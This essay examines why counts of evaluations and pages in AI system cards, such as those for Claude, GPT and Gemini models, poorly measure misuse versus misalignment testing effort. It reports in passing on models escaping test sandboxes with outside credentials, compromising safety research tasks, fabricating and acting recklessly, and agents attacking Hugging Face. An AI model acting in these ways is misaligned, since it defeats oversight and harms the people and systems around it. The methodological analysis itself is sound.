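# Why counts of evaluations and published pages misstate AI testing effort

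## What testing effort is, and how a published count relates to it

Companies that develop large AI models test them for two broad kinds of danger. Misuse testing covers harm that people might do with a model's help, mainly with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Misalignment testing covers whether the model itself might deceive, sabotage or pursue goals its developer did not intend, and whether it could do so unnoticed. Both draw on the same pool of staff time, outside experts' time, compute and money. Testing effort means the resources a developer uses from that pool to test a model.

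A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its testing and safeguards (some developers call it a model card or a safety report). Readers can try to compare a developer's effort on misuse and misalignment by counting the tests or pages that the card devotes to each. If the card lists thirty tests for misalignment and ten for misuse, they can conclude that the developer put about three times as much effort into misalignment, provided that tests in the two groups take about the same effort, are published at about the same rate and take up about the same number of headings. People outside the company usually cannot check these conditions.

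### What a system card lists

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports evaluations in seven areas: tests required by Anthropic's catastrophic-risk policy, cyber, harmlessness, agentic safety (how the model behaves when it acts through tools), alignment, model welfare and general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. The table of contents lists four tests under cyber capabilities: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Someone counting evaluations would probably treat each test as one entry, meaning one evaluation as a public document lists it.

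Neither "misuse" nor "misalignment" is a chapter title, so anyone counting tests by these domains has to sort them first. The chapter on catastrophic risks, for instance, has chemical and biological tests alongside an update on alignment risk. Some tests, such as those of hacking skill, also bear on both dangers. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model, whether these come from misuse or from misalignment. A count by domain needs a rule for such cases, and careful people could choose different rules.

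An evaluation is a test or study, of any size, of what a model can do or tends to do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the usual form, in which evaluators give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. For example, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 software vulnerabilities that other people had already found and published, and that the model found 89.6% of them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to bring it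 out, and bringing it out is part of the testing effort.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) likewise distinguishes what a model "can" do from what it "tends to" do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives a one-question example, which asks whether the model would prefer $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. On average the options are worth $10, $15 and $5. A model that takes the certain $10 has shown some aversion to risk, not a failure at arithmetic. On a larger scale, Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared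 with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

Capability and propensity evaluations can each address either misuse or misalignment. Anthropic's alignment chapter includes a group of tests of the model's ability to evade safeguards, and its harmlessness chapter includes measurements of how the model tends to respond to harmful requests from users.

Red teaming is more open-ended. People or programs try to make a model fail or cause harm in any way they can. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* mentions misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers that could probe the model over several turns and adjust to its answers. For a budget of n attempts, OpenAI counted the model as passing only if it avoided unsafe assistance in all n. Such a test can take little or a lot of effort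 depending on n, but it fits under one heading either way.

### Effort, activity, disclosure and quality

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* opens with the observation that the evaluation of AI systems has mostly focused on capabilities. That could be a statement about hours of work, about the number of tests people have run, or about the number they have published, and it might be true of one and false of another. Four quantities need to be kept apart:

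- effort: the hours, compute and money that go in;
- activity: the evaluations that the developer runs;
- disclosure: the entries and pages that the public sees;
- quality: how much anyone learned.

One exercise from Anthropic's testing of Mythos 5.2 shows how loosely testing effort and published counts are connected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the system card's account of it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked with the model on two research scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths, with 16 participants in each and apparently a limit of 16 hours. If everyone used the full time, the participants spent 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 hours. Designing the scenarios, recruiting the teams and grading their reports would take more time. The exercise counts as one evaluation, or two if each scenario is counted separately. It may add very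 little to a count of published material, since Anthropic put all its human-run biological and chemical evaluations under a single heading in the card for the previous model, Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz questions the quality of the test, because he doubts that the method would give advance warning of a model becoming dangerous, but the hours spent are the same whether or not he is right.

The number of test items is also a poor measure of effort. Anthropic's vulnerability test and its sandbox test each have about 1,800 items, but a reader can't tell from those counts which took longer to build. OpenAI's largest alignment figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Once the software exists, a few engineers can run many such tasks, though the compute may be expensive. OpenAI gives the whole simulation one heading in the card's table of contents.

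*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of the difference between disclosure and quality. It scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how thoroughly each described its own context, and deliberately did not assess the testing itself. A report that openly states that nobody reviewed the work, and justifies the omission, earns full marks for that item, so a weak test reported openly can score higher than a strong test reported vaguely.

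Staufer and colleagues also found that effort is among the details published reports most often omit. Only 7 of the 20 reports specified the resources available to the evaluators, which included compute, time and the level of access to the model. Only 2 of 21 governance frameworks (laws, voluntary standards and company policies) required or recommended that evaluators report these resources. One expert they interviewed said that resources, including time, are often hard to measure in a chaotic situation. Even the developer may therefore have no exact record of the hours.

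These reports are old by the standards of the field, and some evaluators have since adopted a standard called AEF-1, under which they disclose the conditions of their work. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biological capabilities of models, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with Astra before its release and received four. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. The number of days is a useful measure of an input, but it measures access rather than effort, since twenty people can do far more work in four days than two people can.

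### From hours to entries

A little algebra makes it easier to see what a count depends on. Take one model and one risk domain, say misuse, and let

- E be the effort in that domain, in hours;
- c be the mean effort per evaluation, in hours;
- r be the publication rate, the share of evaluations run that appear in the public document;
- s be the mean number of entries per published evaluation;
- N be the number of entries that a reader counts.

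A developer that spends E hours on evaluations costing c hours each runs E/c of them. It publishes a share r, which leaves E × r / c. Each published evaluation shows up as s entries, so

**N = E × r × s / c**

The value of s is above 1 when the developer spreads one study over several headings and below 1 when several tests share a heading, as presumably happens under titles such as "Additional informational assessments" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The page count is N multiplied by p, the mean number of pages per entry.

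To compare two domains, A and B, write the formula once for each and divide:

N_A / N_B = (E_A / E_B) × (r_A / r_B) × (s_A / s_B) × (c_B / c_A)

The reader knows the left-hand side and wants the ratio of efforts. Rearranging gives

**E_A / E_B = (N_A / N_B) × (c_A / c_B) × (r_B / r_A) × (s_B / s_A)**

The ratio of efforts equals the ratio of counts, corrected for how much effort an evaluation takes in each domain, how often the developer publishes, and how finely it divides what it publishes. A comparison of pages needs a fourth correction, p_B / p_A.

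The formula follows from the definitions of c, r and s, so it holds for every company. Reading the ratio of counts as the ratio of efforts assumes that the three corrections multiply to 1, which may not be true.

E must be measured in a single unit. The formula works with either staff hours or computing hours, but the value of c differs, and a domain that ranks high on one may rank low on the other. Adding the two requires converting them to a common unit, usually money.

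The other is that c is an average over all the evaluations the developer ran, including those it withheld. Suppose a developer runs ten tests of 10 hours each and publishes them, then runs one study of 900 hours and withholds it. The true effort is 1,000 hours. An outsider who knew the exact publication rate, 10/11, but took c from the published tests would calculate 10 × 10 ÷ (10/11) = 110 hours. Knowing how many tests are missing does not help much if the missing ones are large. There is also no reason to expect the published tests to be a fair sample, since developers decide what goes into their own cards. Staufer and colleagues note that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to influence the reporting.

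### An invented example

Suppose a developer spends 2,000 hours testing for misuse and 2,000 testing for misalignment. Its misuse evaluations are large studies with outside experts, and it publishes half of them. Its misalignment evaluations are smaller and mostly automated, and it publishes all of them. Every figure in the table is made up.

| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (E) | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
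| Effort per evaluation (c) | 500 hours | 100 hours |
| Evaluations run (E/c) | 4 | 20 |
| Publication rate (r) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Evaluations published | 2 | 20 |
| Entries per published evaluation (s) | 1 | 1 |
| Entries in the system card (N) | 2 | 20 |

The card lists ten entries on misalignment for every one on misuse. Using this count to measure effort puts misalignment at 20/22 of the total, or 91%, when its true share is half. With misalignment as domain A, the corrected ratio of efforts is 10 × (100/500) × (0.5/1) × (1/1) = 1. The difference in effort per evaluation accounts for a factor of five, and the difference in publication accounts for a factor of two.

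The error can persist even after very large changes in what the developer does. If the developer doubled its misuse effort to 4,000 hours and changed nothing else, the card would have 4 entries on misuse and 20 on misalignment, even though misuse received twice the effort. The two counts would be equal only when misuse testing reached 20,000 hours, ten times the effort on misalignment.

The count can also change without any change in the testing. Suppose the card's editor lists each of the two published misuse studies under five headings, one for each part. Misuse now has 10 entries, and the ratio falls from 10:1 to 2:1.

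Counting pages is sometimes more accurate than counting entries, because a large study tends to need more room. If each misuse entry ran to eight pages and each misalignment entry to two, the card would have 16 pages on misuse and 40 on misalignment, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, which is much nearer the truth. But if the developer kept each misuse entry to one page because the details were dangerous, and gave each misalignment entry three pages with sample transcripts, the page counts would be 60 and 2. That ratio of 30 to 1 is three times the ratio of entries, and further from the truth. A page count reflects effort only if length follows effort, and the count alone is no evidence that it does.

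### When a count works, and how fast it fails

If c, r and s are the same in both domains, all the corrections equal 1 and the ratio of counts equals the ratio of efforts. Suppose a developer spends 3,000 hours on one domain and 1,000 on another, each evaluation takes 100 hours, and the developer publishes half of them with one entry each. It runs 30 evaluations in the first domain and 10 in the second, and publishes 15 and 5. The published counts give shares of 75% and 25%, which match the shares of hours. But the card lists only 20 of the 40 evaluations, and a reader who does not know c cannot convert either number into hours.

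Strictly, only the combination r × s / c has to match, so a domain whose evaluations take twice as many hours will still be counted in proportion to its effort if the developer happens to split each evaluation into twice as many entries. It would be unwise to rely on this, since whoever chooses the headings has no particular reason to make their number proportional to hours.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons over time and between companies. A rise in one developer's misalignment entries from one card to the next is some evidence of more effort, provided that its testing and publishing habits have not changed, but those habits do change. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection (attacks that slip malicious instructions to a model) from the GPT-6 Astra card because recent models had saturated them. It also revised the alignment section and added appendices in the four weeks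 after publication, so the count for a single model can depend on when someone downloads the card. Comparisons between companies are even weaker evidence. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of model documentation from five leading developers, found major differences in scope, depth, structure and emphasis, and singled out Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 as the most granular. A company that reports in more detail will have more entries for the same work.

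Suppose each of the three corrections is known only to within a factor of 2 either way. The errors multiply, so if all three lean in the same direction, the true ratio of efforts could be as low as one eighth of the ratio of counts or as high as eight times it (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). A count of 3 to 1 in favour of misalignment would then be compatible with anything from 24 to 1 in favour of misalignment to nearly 3 to 1 in favour of misuse. A count of 10 to 1 would leave a range from 1.25 to 1 up to 80 to 1. Being sure which domain received more effort would require a count ratio above 8, or above 16 for pages, which need a fourth, equally uncertain correction.

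These are worst cases, and errors usually cancel to some extent. If the three corrections were independent, and each were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale (where halving and doubling are equally far from 1), the true ratio would be within a factor of about 4 of the count ratio 95% of the time. A count of 5 to 1 would then be fairly good evidence that the domain with the higher count received more testing effort.

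This more reassuring figure assumes that a study's cost and its chance of being published are independent, and they may not be. A study that needs dozens of outside experts to work on pathogens is expensive, and a developer would plausibly also hesitate to publish its results. High cost and low publication would then occur together, and each makes the testing effort in a domain look smaller than it is. In the invented example, a factor of five and a factor of two combined in this way to turn equal effort into a count of 10 to 1.

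## Page counts in system cards and safety reports

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, covered seven companies in a July 2025 sheet of indicators. The sheet lists the length of each company's main document on a model and the number of pages on each topic. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had 122 pages, OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini had 31.5, and Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17. DeepSeek's report on R1 had 22 pages, none on safety evaluations. The institute found no card for xAI's Grok 3.

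Total length shows how much a company wrote about a model, but seeing how it divided its testing requires page counts for each topic. By the institute's page ranges, Anthropic's Opus 4 card has 30 pages on misalignment, 16 on biological and chemical weapons, and 7 on hacking. OpenAI's o3 card has 11 pages on weapons and hacking combined and 2 on misalignment, both about tests by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. If page counts were proportional to effort, misalignment would have received 57% of Anthropic's effort on these subjects and 15% of OpenAI's.

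### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute published page ranges for a newer set of models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 50–114 (65 pages) | 7–8, 13–15, 43 (6 pages) |
| Biological and chemical | 125–136 (12 pages) | 23–27 (5 pages) |
| Cyber | 32–45 (14 pages) | 27–35 (9 pages) |
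| Biological, chemical and cyber together | 26 pages | 14 pages |
| Misalignment pages per misuse page | 2.5 | 0.43 |

The GPT-5 total of 14 pages counts page 27 twice, as the end of the biological range and the start of the cyber range, so the correct total is 13. The institute cites one more page on cyber at the end of the Sonnet 4.5 card. Neither detail matters much. Misalignment takes up about 70% of Anthropic's pages on these subjects and about 30% of OpenAI's.

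A reader of the Sonnet 4.5 card posted the length of every section on a forum, and the counts match the institute's, with 65 pages for the alignment assessment and 14 for cyber. The reader's ranges start and end one page earlier, probably because one count used printed page numbers and the other used positions in the file. The alignment assessment made up 44% of the card's 147 pages. The next longest section, at 25 pages, covered the tests that Anthropic's catastrophic-risk policy requires, and the institute's ranges split it about equally between biology and the automation of AI research. The GPT-5 ranges come from the institute alone.

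Anthropic's ratio of misalignment pages to misuse pages is nearly six times OpenAI's. If the two companies had divided their effort the same way, the whole gap would have to come from differences in what they published and how they wrote it up, some of which are easy to find.

One is a single large study, a white-box investigation that fills 26 of Anthropic's 65 pages, in which researchers examined the model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. The institute calls this the first public effort of its kind on a frontier model, and a new method takes a lot of explaining. Without those pages, the ratio for Sonnet 4.5 falls from 2.5 to 1.5, and the gap between the companies falls from nearly six times to 3.5 times. The 26 pages report real work, so removing them does not correct the count, but it shows how much the comparison depends on one study and on Anthropic's decision to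 write it up at length in the card.

The result also depends on how a reader classifies tests of whether a model can do AI research by itself. The table above leaves out these tests, which take up 12 pages in the Sonnet 4.5 card and 9 in the GPT-5 card. They could reasonably count as misalignment testing, because a model that can do this research unaided could be harder for people to control. The GPT-5 card would then have 14 separate pages on misalignment and 13 on misuse. Misalignment's share of OpenAI's counted pages would rise from about a third to about half without any additional testing or writing.

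Company policy also affects how many pages a topic gets. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which called for a full account of the tests. The framework listed sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, only as a "research category", and the institute found one page on it. Policy may also influence what a company tests, so some of the difference in pages could reflect a real difference in effort.

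Comparing the two companies' page ratios requires eight corrections, four for each company. If the corrections are independent and each is uncertain by a factor of 2 either way, as in the earlier calculation, two companies that divided their effort identically would show a gap this large about 12% of the time. The page counts are therefore some evidence, though fairly weak, that Anthropic gave misalignment a larger share of its effort than OpenAI did, and they are a poor guide to how much larger that share was. A factor of 2 probably also understates the uncertainty in pages per entry, as some of the examples below suggest.

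### Deciding which pages to count

People can disagree about the number of pages even within one document. The institute's July sheet places the alignment section of the Opus 4 card on pages 19–48 in one cell and on pages 22–51 in another. Both ranges contain 30 pages, but the institute writes 30 next to one and 29 next to the other because it sometimes includes both end pages and sometimes subtracts the first page number from the last. It likewise counts pages 2–8 of the o3 card as 7 pages and pages 11–27 as 16. The difference hardly matters in a long section, but it matters a lot for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose misalignment tests are on pages 15–16, which is either one page or two.

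Cards also change after publication. On 24 November 2025, Anthropic added a section on page 34 of the Claude Opus 4.5 card, which could have moved every page after it. The institute's two sheets refer to different editions of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. In the later edition, the pages on biological and similar weapons moved from 9–11 to 12–14, and the cyber section grew from three pages to four.

A much larger problem is that companies put related material in other documents. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it also published a separate 25-page report on its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The system card alone has 30 pages on misalignment and 23 on weapons and hacking. Adding the safeguards report raises the second figure to 48, so misuse gets more pages than misalignment. Counting the report is reasonable because it presents evidence that the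 safeguards work, which required testing, although much of it describes the safeguards themselves.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, including the other document changes the result in the opposite direction. In the November sheet, Google's card has 2 pages on misalignment and 6 on weapons and hacking, so misalignment has 25% of the pages. Adding the 45-page paper in which Google published the details of its misalignment tests gives 47 pages against 6, or 89%. But Google has also described its cyber tests in a technical report and separate papers, so a fair count would have to include those too. A paper about a method is also useful for every later model the company tests with it, so assigning all 45 pages to one model overstates what Google did for that model.

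Anthropic now also puts some of its misalignment material outside its system cards. It added links to a separate Sabotage Risk Report to the Opus 4.6 card four days after the date of the card's first corrections. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it refers readers to a risk report from August 2026.

Web pages have no fixed page count. The institute's figure of 14.5 pages for Meta's Llama 4 card comes from printing the web page in a browser, so a larger font would increase it. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card as a web page without page numbers. One of the appendices it added later covers a different product, "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

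### The two documents for Gemini 4 Argon

The page count for Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model Google announced in autumn 2026, depends heavily on which document is counted. thezvi puts the model card at 14 pages and the safety report at 217. The difference is deliberate, as the introduction to Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews". On its frontier safety page, Google DeepMind says that the model cards summarise the full results in the safety reports.

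Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 had 232 pages, according to the blogger kingjinsight, who listed the pages in each section. Google's two documents together have 231 pages, but its model card has only 14, so comparing the two companies' cards alone makes it look as if Google had barely tested its model.

The contents list in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives CBRN risks 12 pages, cybersecurity 7 and harmful manipulation 15. These page counts don't show that Google spent twice as much effort on manipulation as on cybersecurity. In the passages that thezvi quotes, Google wrote that it could not rule out the model approaching its threshold for helping with high-impact cyberattacks, so it had good reason to test hacking thoroughly.

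Some of the length comes from Google's template, which gives each of the three misuse domains an overview, a discussion of threats, an assessment against the policy's thresholds, an account of outside testing and a conclusion. In the cyber chapter, the assessment runs from page 35 to page 37, about two of the seven pages. If the other five pages are roughly fixed, doubling the assessment material would lengthen the chapter from 7 pages to 9, or by 29%. Page counts therefore understate differences between domains in the amount of assessment material. The template also makes a report longer each time the company adds a domain or a type of threshold. For example, an April 2026 addition to Google DeepMind's (2025) post on an earlier revision of the policy introduces "Tracked Capability Levels", which have their own headings in the Argon report.

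The report also has at least 25 pages on misalignment, excluding five on the automation of AI research, while the Gemini 2.5 Pro card had two. The section on loss of control starts on page 63 and includes an alignment assessment that starts on page 90. Google said it had added three assessments, which cover how far AI research inside the company is automated, loss-of-control risks, and how its models tend to behave. It also said it had chosen to expand its reporting for transparency. Both the testing and the reporting therefore grew, and the page count cannot show how much of the added length came from each.

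### What makes a section long

Misalignment findings often need more room than misuse findings because the evidence is an account of what a model did, and readers need context to judge whether the model was deceptive or mistaken. In the Opus 4.7 card, kingjinsight found seven labelled examples from transcripts, with titles such as "Reckless action" and "Fabrication", each followed by comments on what had gone wrong. By contrast, the result of a hacking test can be a success rate in a table. Withholding details may make the sections on weapons even shorter.

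Testing done by computers may take very little space to report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip, converted to a standard chip model) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals on many topics. The section on this search is about one page long. Tests of whether people can monitor the model's written reasoning take up about five pages. OpenAI does not give the GPU hours for those tests, but they would have needed about 3.5 million to match the jailbreak search in hours per page.

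Figures and comparisons also add length. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI plotted results at several levels of reasoning effort (how long the model thinks) instead of giving a single score. A graph takes up more space than a number, but it also requires more testing, since someone has to run the model at each level. Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 with both its predecessor and a more capable internal model. If the company already had the older results, the extra columns and paragraphs required almost no additional testing.

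Companies write longer sections when they report a kind of test for the first time. The institute described the 30-page section in the Opus 4 card as the industry's first comprehensive alignment assessment, and Anthropic had to explain what it was looking for and why, as well as what it found. Familiar tests need less explanation. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated a set of image tests it had introduced with an earlier product, and reported them in a short paragraph, a table and a sentence on the results. A test that has become routine may take as many hours as before even though its section is much shorter.

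Unexpected events can lengthen a section after testing ends. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added an explanation of how one of its alignment tests related to training and to that incident. It also added examples of the model's reasoning and removed a graph it thought might confuse people. The section changed because readers needed more explanation, and most of the edits involved no new testing.

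An important unfavourable finding can still get very few pages, however much work went into it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at a centre for AI security, criticises how Anthropic presented some unfavourable results. A UK government institute had found in tests that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included the result, but in the researchers' view did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

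Companies also write these documents to justify a release. Samadi argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that the documents use evaluation results to support a claim that the model is ready for deployment. If so, their length depends partly on how hard that claim is to support. Anthropic wrote the 25-page safeguards report for Opus 4 because it had classified the model as needing a higher level of protection. When a new model resembles an old one, the company can rely on earlier work. Anthropic based part of its case for Claude Opus 5 on its earlier assessment of Fable 5, reporting that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Some of the testing behind that conclusion was done on Fable 5 and appears in a different card.

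Outside obligations influence what companies include. Fortune (2025) describes voluntary commitments that Google made under a G7 code and at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to be open about its risk assessments. A legal duty to report would have a similar effect, adding pages on the required subjects however much work the company had done on them. The extra material may also appear elsewhere. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links to a separate compliance framework.

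Readers also put some pressure on companies to publish longer cards. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called OpenAI's card "stingy" compared with the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes. He welcomed Google's 217 pages on Argon but found the report frustrating, because it often focused on the wrong details and gave scores he could not interpret. If companies learn that readers reward length, cards will probably grow faster than the testing behind them.

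### Page counts in more recent cards

Anthropic's system cards have grown quickly. The Claude Opus 4.5 card had 150 pages (dave.engineer, *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card*, 2025), and the next one, for Opus 4.6, had 212 (ypyl, *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, 2026). The Opus 4.7 card had 232 pages, nearly twice as many as the Opus 4 card.

This growth makes percentages of a whole card misleading. Alignment had 65 pages in the Sonnet 4.5 card and 60 in the Opus 4.7 card, yet its share fell from 44% to 26%. The section on model welfare (whether the model has interests that matter morally) grew from 9 pages to about 40, and the Opus 4.7 card also had a 33-page section on general capabilities. The drop in alignment's share therefore does not show that Anthropic lost interest in it. Comparing misalignment directly with misuse, as the next table does, is safer.

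| Card | Misalignment pages | Weapons and hacking pages | Misalignment share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 30 | 23 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 65 | 26 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 60 | at most 40 | at least 60% |
| o3 (2025) | 2 | 11 | 15% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6 | 13 | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | about 20 | about 22 | about 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 2 | 6 | 25% |
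| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | at least 25 | 19 | at least 57% |

The 2025 figures come from the institute's ranges, and the 2026 figures come from kingjinsight's list and the companies' own tables of contents. The 40 pages for Opus 4.7 are a maximum because the section on catastrophic risks also covers the automation of AI research and some alignment risks. The 20 pages for GPT-5.6 include three on outside tests for sandbagging and undermining safeguards. The table leaves out separate papers and reports, as well as the chapters on safeguards in the GPT-5.6 and Argon documents.

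The wide gap of 2025 had mostly closed by 2026. OpenAI's share tripled between o3 and GPT-5.6, and Google's more than doubled between its two models. Within a year, the Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 figures no longer described the two companies accurately.

OpenAI probably did increase its misalignment testing over this period, and the best evidence is the content of the sections. For GPT-5, the institute listed tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception and sandbagging. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also simulated deployment on past conversations and on its own internal traffic, and studied whether the model reasoned about how it would be graded. These new kinds of work are hard to explain as a change in writing style. But the table doesn't show whether misalignment's share of the hours also tripled.

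The GPT-6 Astra card has no page numbers, so it cannot go in the table, but its opening summary gives some idea of OpenAI's emphasis. Three of the seven points are mainly about alignment, monitoring for misalignment, and how well people can follow the model's reasoning. In the GPT-5.6 summary, published eight weeks earlier, none of the six points was mainly about misalignment, although one mentioned it. Eight weeks is a short time for a company to reorganise its testing, and the attack on Hugging Face happened between the two publications. It seems more likely that OpenAI changed what it prioritised in explaining its work, and perhaps some of the work too.

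### What page counts are good for

One advantage of page counts is that a person with a table of contents can produce the figures for a card in a few minutes, without access to the company. The counts are also fairly easy to reproduce once people agree on which documents to include and how to treat shared pages, as the two matching counts of the Sonnet 4.5 card suggest. Few other measures of a company's testing are so easy for an outsider to check.

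Page counts also show what a company chose to explain. Anthropic's 26 pages on white-box methods let other researchers examine those methods, and a one-paragraph report of the same study would have been less useful to them. Someone studying transparency might reasonably want to know how many pages a company gives to each danger, however long the work took.

A missing section can also be informative, but what it indicates depends on why it is missing. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a spokesperson told Fortune that the model had gone through testing before release. Fortune reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. That explanation leaves open how much testing OpenAI had done.

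When an otherwise informative card omits a subject, that is stronger evidence that the company did little testing on it. Meta mentioned tests of weapons and hacking risks in the Llama 4 card, with few details and no quantitative results, but the institute found nothing on misalignment. Meta could have mentioned misalignment tests in one sentence, as it did for the others, and would have had little reason to keep them secret. Meta therefore probably did much less misalignment testing than misuse testing for Llama 4, or none. This argument is weaker for a company that routinely reports misalignment work in separate papers, because a reader would first have to check that no such paper exists.

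## What counts as one evaluation

Counting evaluations avoids one weakness of counting pages, because a test counts once whether the company describes it in a paragraph or a chapter. But it is hard to decide where one evaluation ends and the next begins. Companies group their tests in different ways, and two people reading the same card can reach very different totals.

### Cyber tests for three models

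The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 sheet lists the cyber tests each company reported and the number of challenges in each. Claude Opus 4 has seven named tests. Five are sets of capture-the-flag challenges (breaking into a computer system to find hidden text), one is a set of three cyber ranges (simulated networks to attack), and one is Cybench, a public benchmark of capture-the-flag challenges. Together they contain 15 + 22 + 9 + 8 + 4 + 3 + 39 = 100 challenges. OpenAI's o3 has two tests, one with 100 challenges and one with two range scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro has four, with 13 + 13 + 3 + 50 = 79 challenges.

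Anthropic has 7 named tests to OpenAI's 2, but the two companies have almost the same number of challenges, 100 for Anthropic and 102 for OpenAI. Most of the gap in named tests comes from layout. Anthropic gave web, cryptography, exploitation, reverse engineering and network challenges a heading each, while OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* lists five similar categories under one heading. OpenAI would have had six named tests if it had used Anthropic's layout.

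The sheet's challenge counts don't fully match the companies' own cards. Anthropic notes that its breakdown by category already includes the Cybench results, so the sheet's total of 100 counts some challenges twice. If all 39 Cybench challenges are among the 58 in the five categories, Opus 4 faced 58 challenges and three ranges, or 61 in all.

Even that figure is uncertain. *From Scripts to Strategy*, an article by Irregular, the security firm whose challenges Anthropic used, counts 48 challenges in the same five categories, of which Opus 4 solved 31 and the smaller Sonnet 4 solved 25. Anthropic's card reports the same numbers solved, but out of 58. Opus 4's success rate is 65% with the first total and 53% with the second. Irregular also describes the 48 as its own suite, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's note about Cybench, since 48 challenges from Irregular and 39 from Cybench would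 total 87, not 58.

For o3, OpenAI reports "over 100" capture-the-flag challenges and the two range scenarios. Its card also reports tests by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) on 19 easy, 13 medium and 4 hard challenges, which the institute left out of its cyber entry. The sheet therefore counts this firm's challenges for Anthropic, which reported them as part of its own suite, but not for OpenAI, which reported them as outside testing.

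The results table in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) covers 150 challenges, 48 in one set and 102 in another. The larger set has 13 hard challenges, 13 medium ones and 76 easy ones. The institute's figures for the older tests are 13 in-house challenges, 13 from the training site Hack The Box and 3 on detecting vulnerabilities. Perhaps the institute counted three collections of vulnerability problems where Google counted the 76 problems inside them, but that is a guess.

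| | Named tests in the sheet | Challenges in the sheet | Challenges in the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 100 | 61, if Cybench overlaps completely |
| o3 | 2 | 102 | over 138, with Pattern Labs |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 79 | 150 |

Google ranks first and Anthropic last by challenges in the cards, but Anthropic ranks first by names, and Google ranks last by challenges in the sheet.

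None of these rankings is good evidence about effort, because challenges differ so much in size. Anthropic rated a challenge as easy if one person would need less than an hour and a half to solve it, and as hard if the person would need far more than four hours. Half of its 58 challenges were easy. Each of its three ranges, developed with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, simulated a network of 25 to 50 machines. Yet each range adds one to the count of challenges, the same as an easy exercise on a single website.

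### Five levels of counting

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, propose a fixed set of levels for describing results. They object to the usual practice of reporting a result as a model, a benchmark name and a score, because most benchmarks have parts, and two scores under the same name may refer to different parts. Their scheme has five levels:

| Level | What it is | Example |
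|---|---|---|
| Family | Benchmarks with a common subject or origin | SWE-bench, a family of programming tests |
| Composite | Several benchmarks presented together | The Artificial Analysis Index |
| Benchmark | One test with its own data and scoring method | MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge |
| Split | A part of a benchmark | Algebra, within a mathematics test |
| Metric | The rule that produces the score | The share of answers that are correct |

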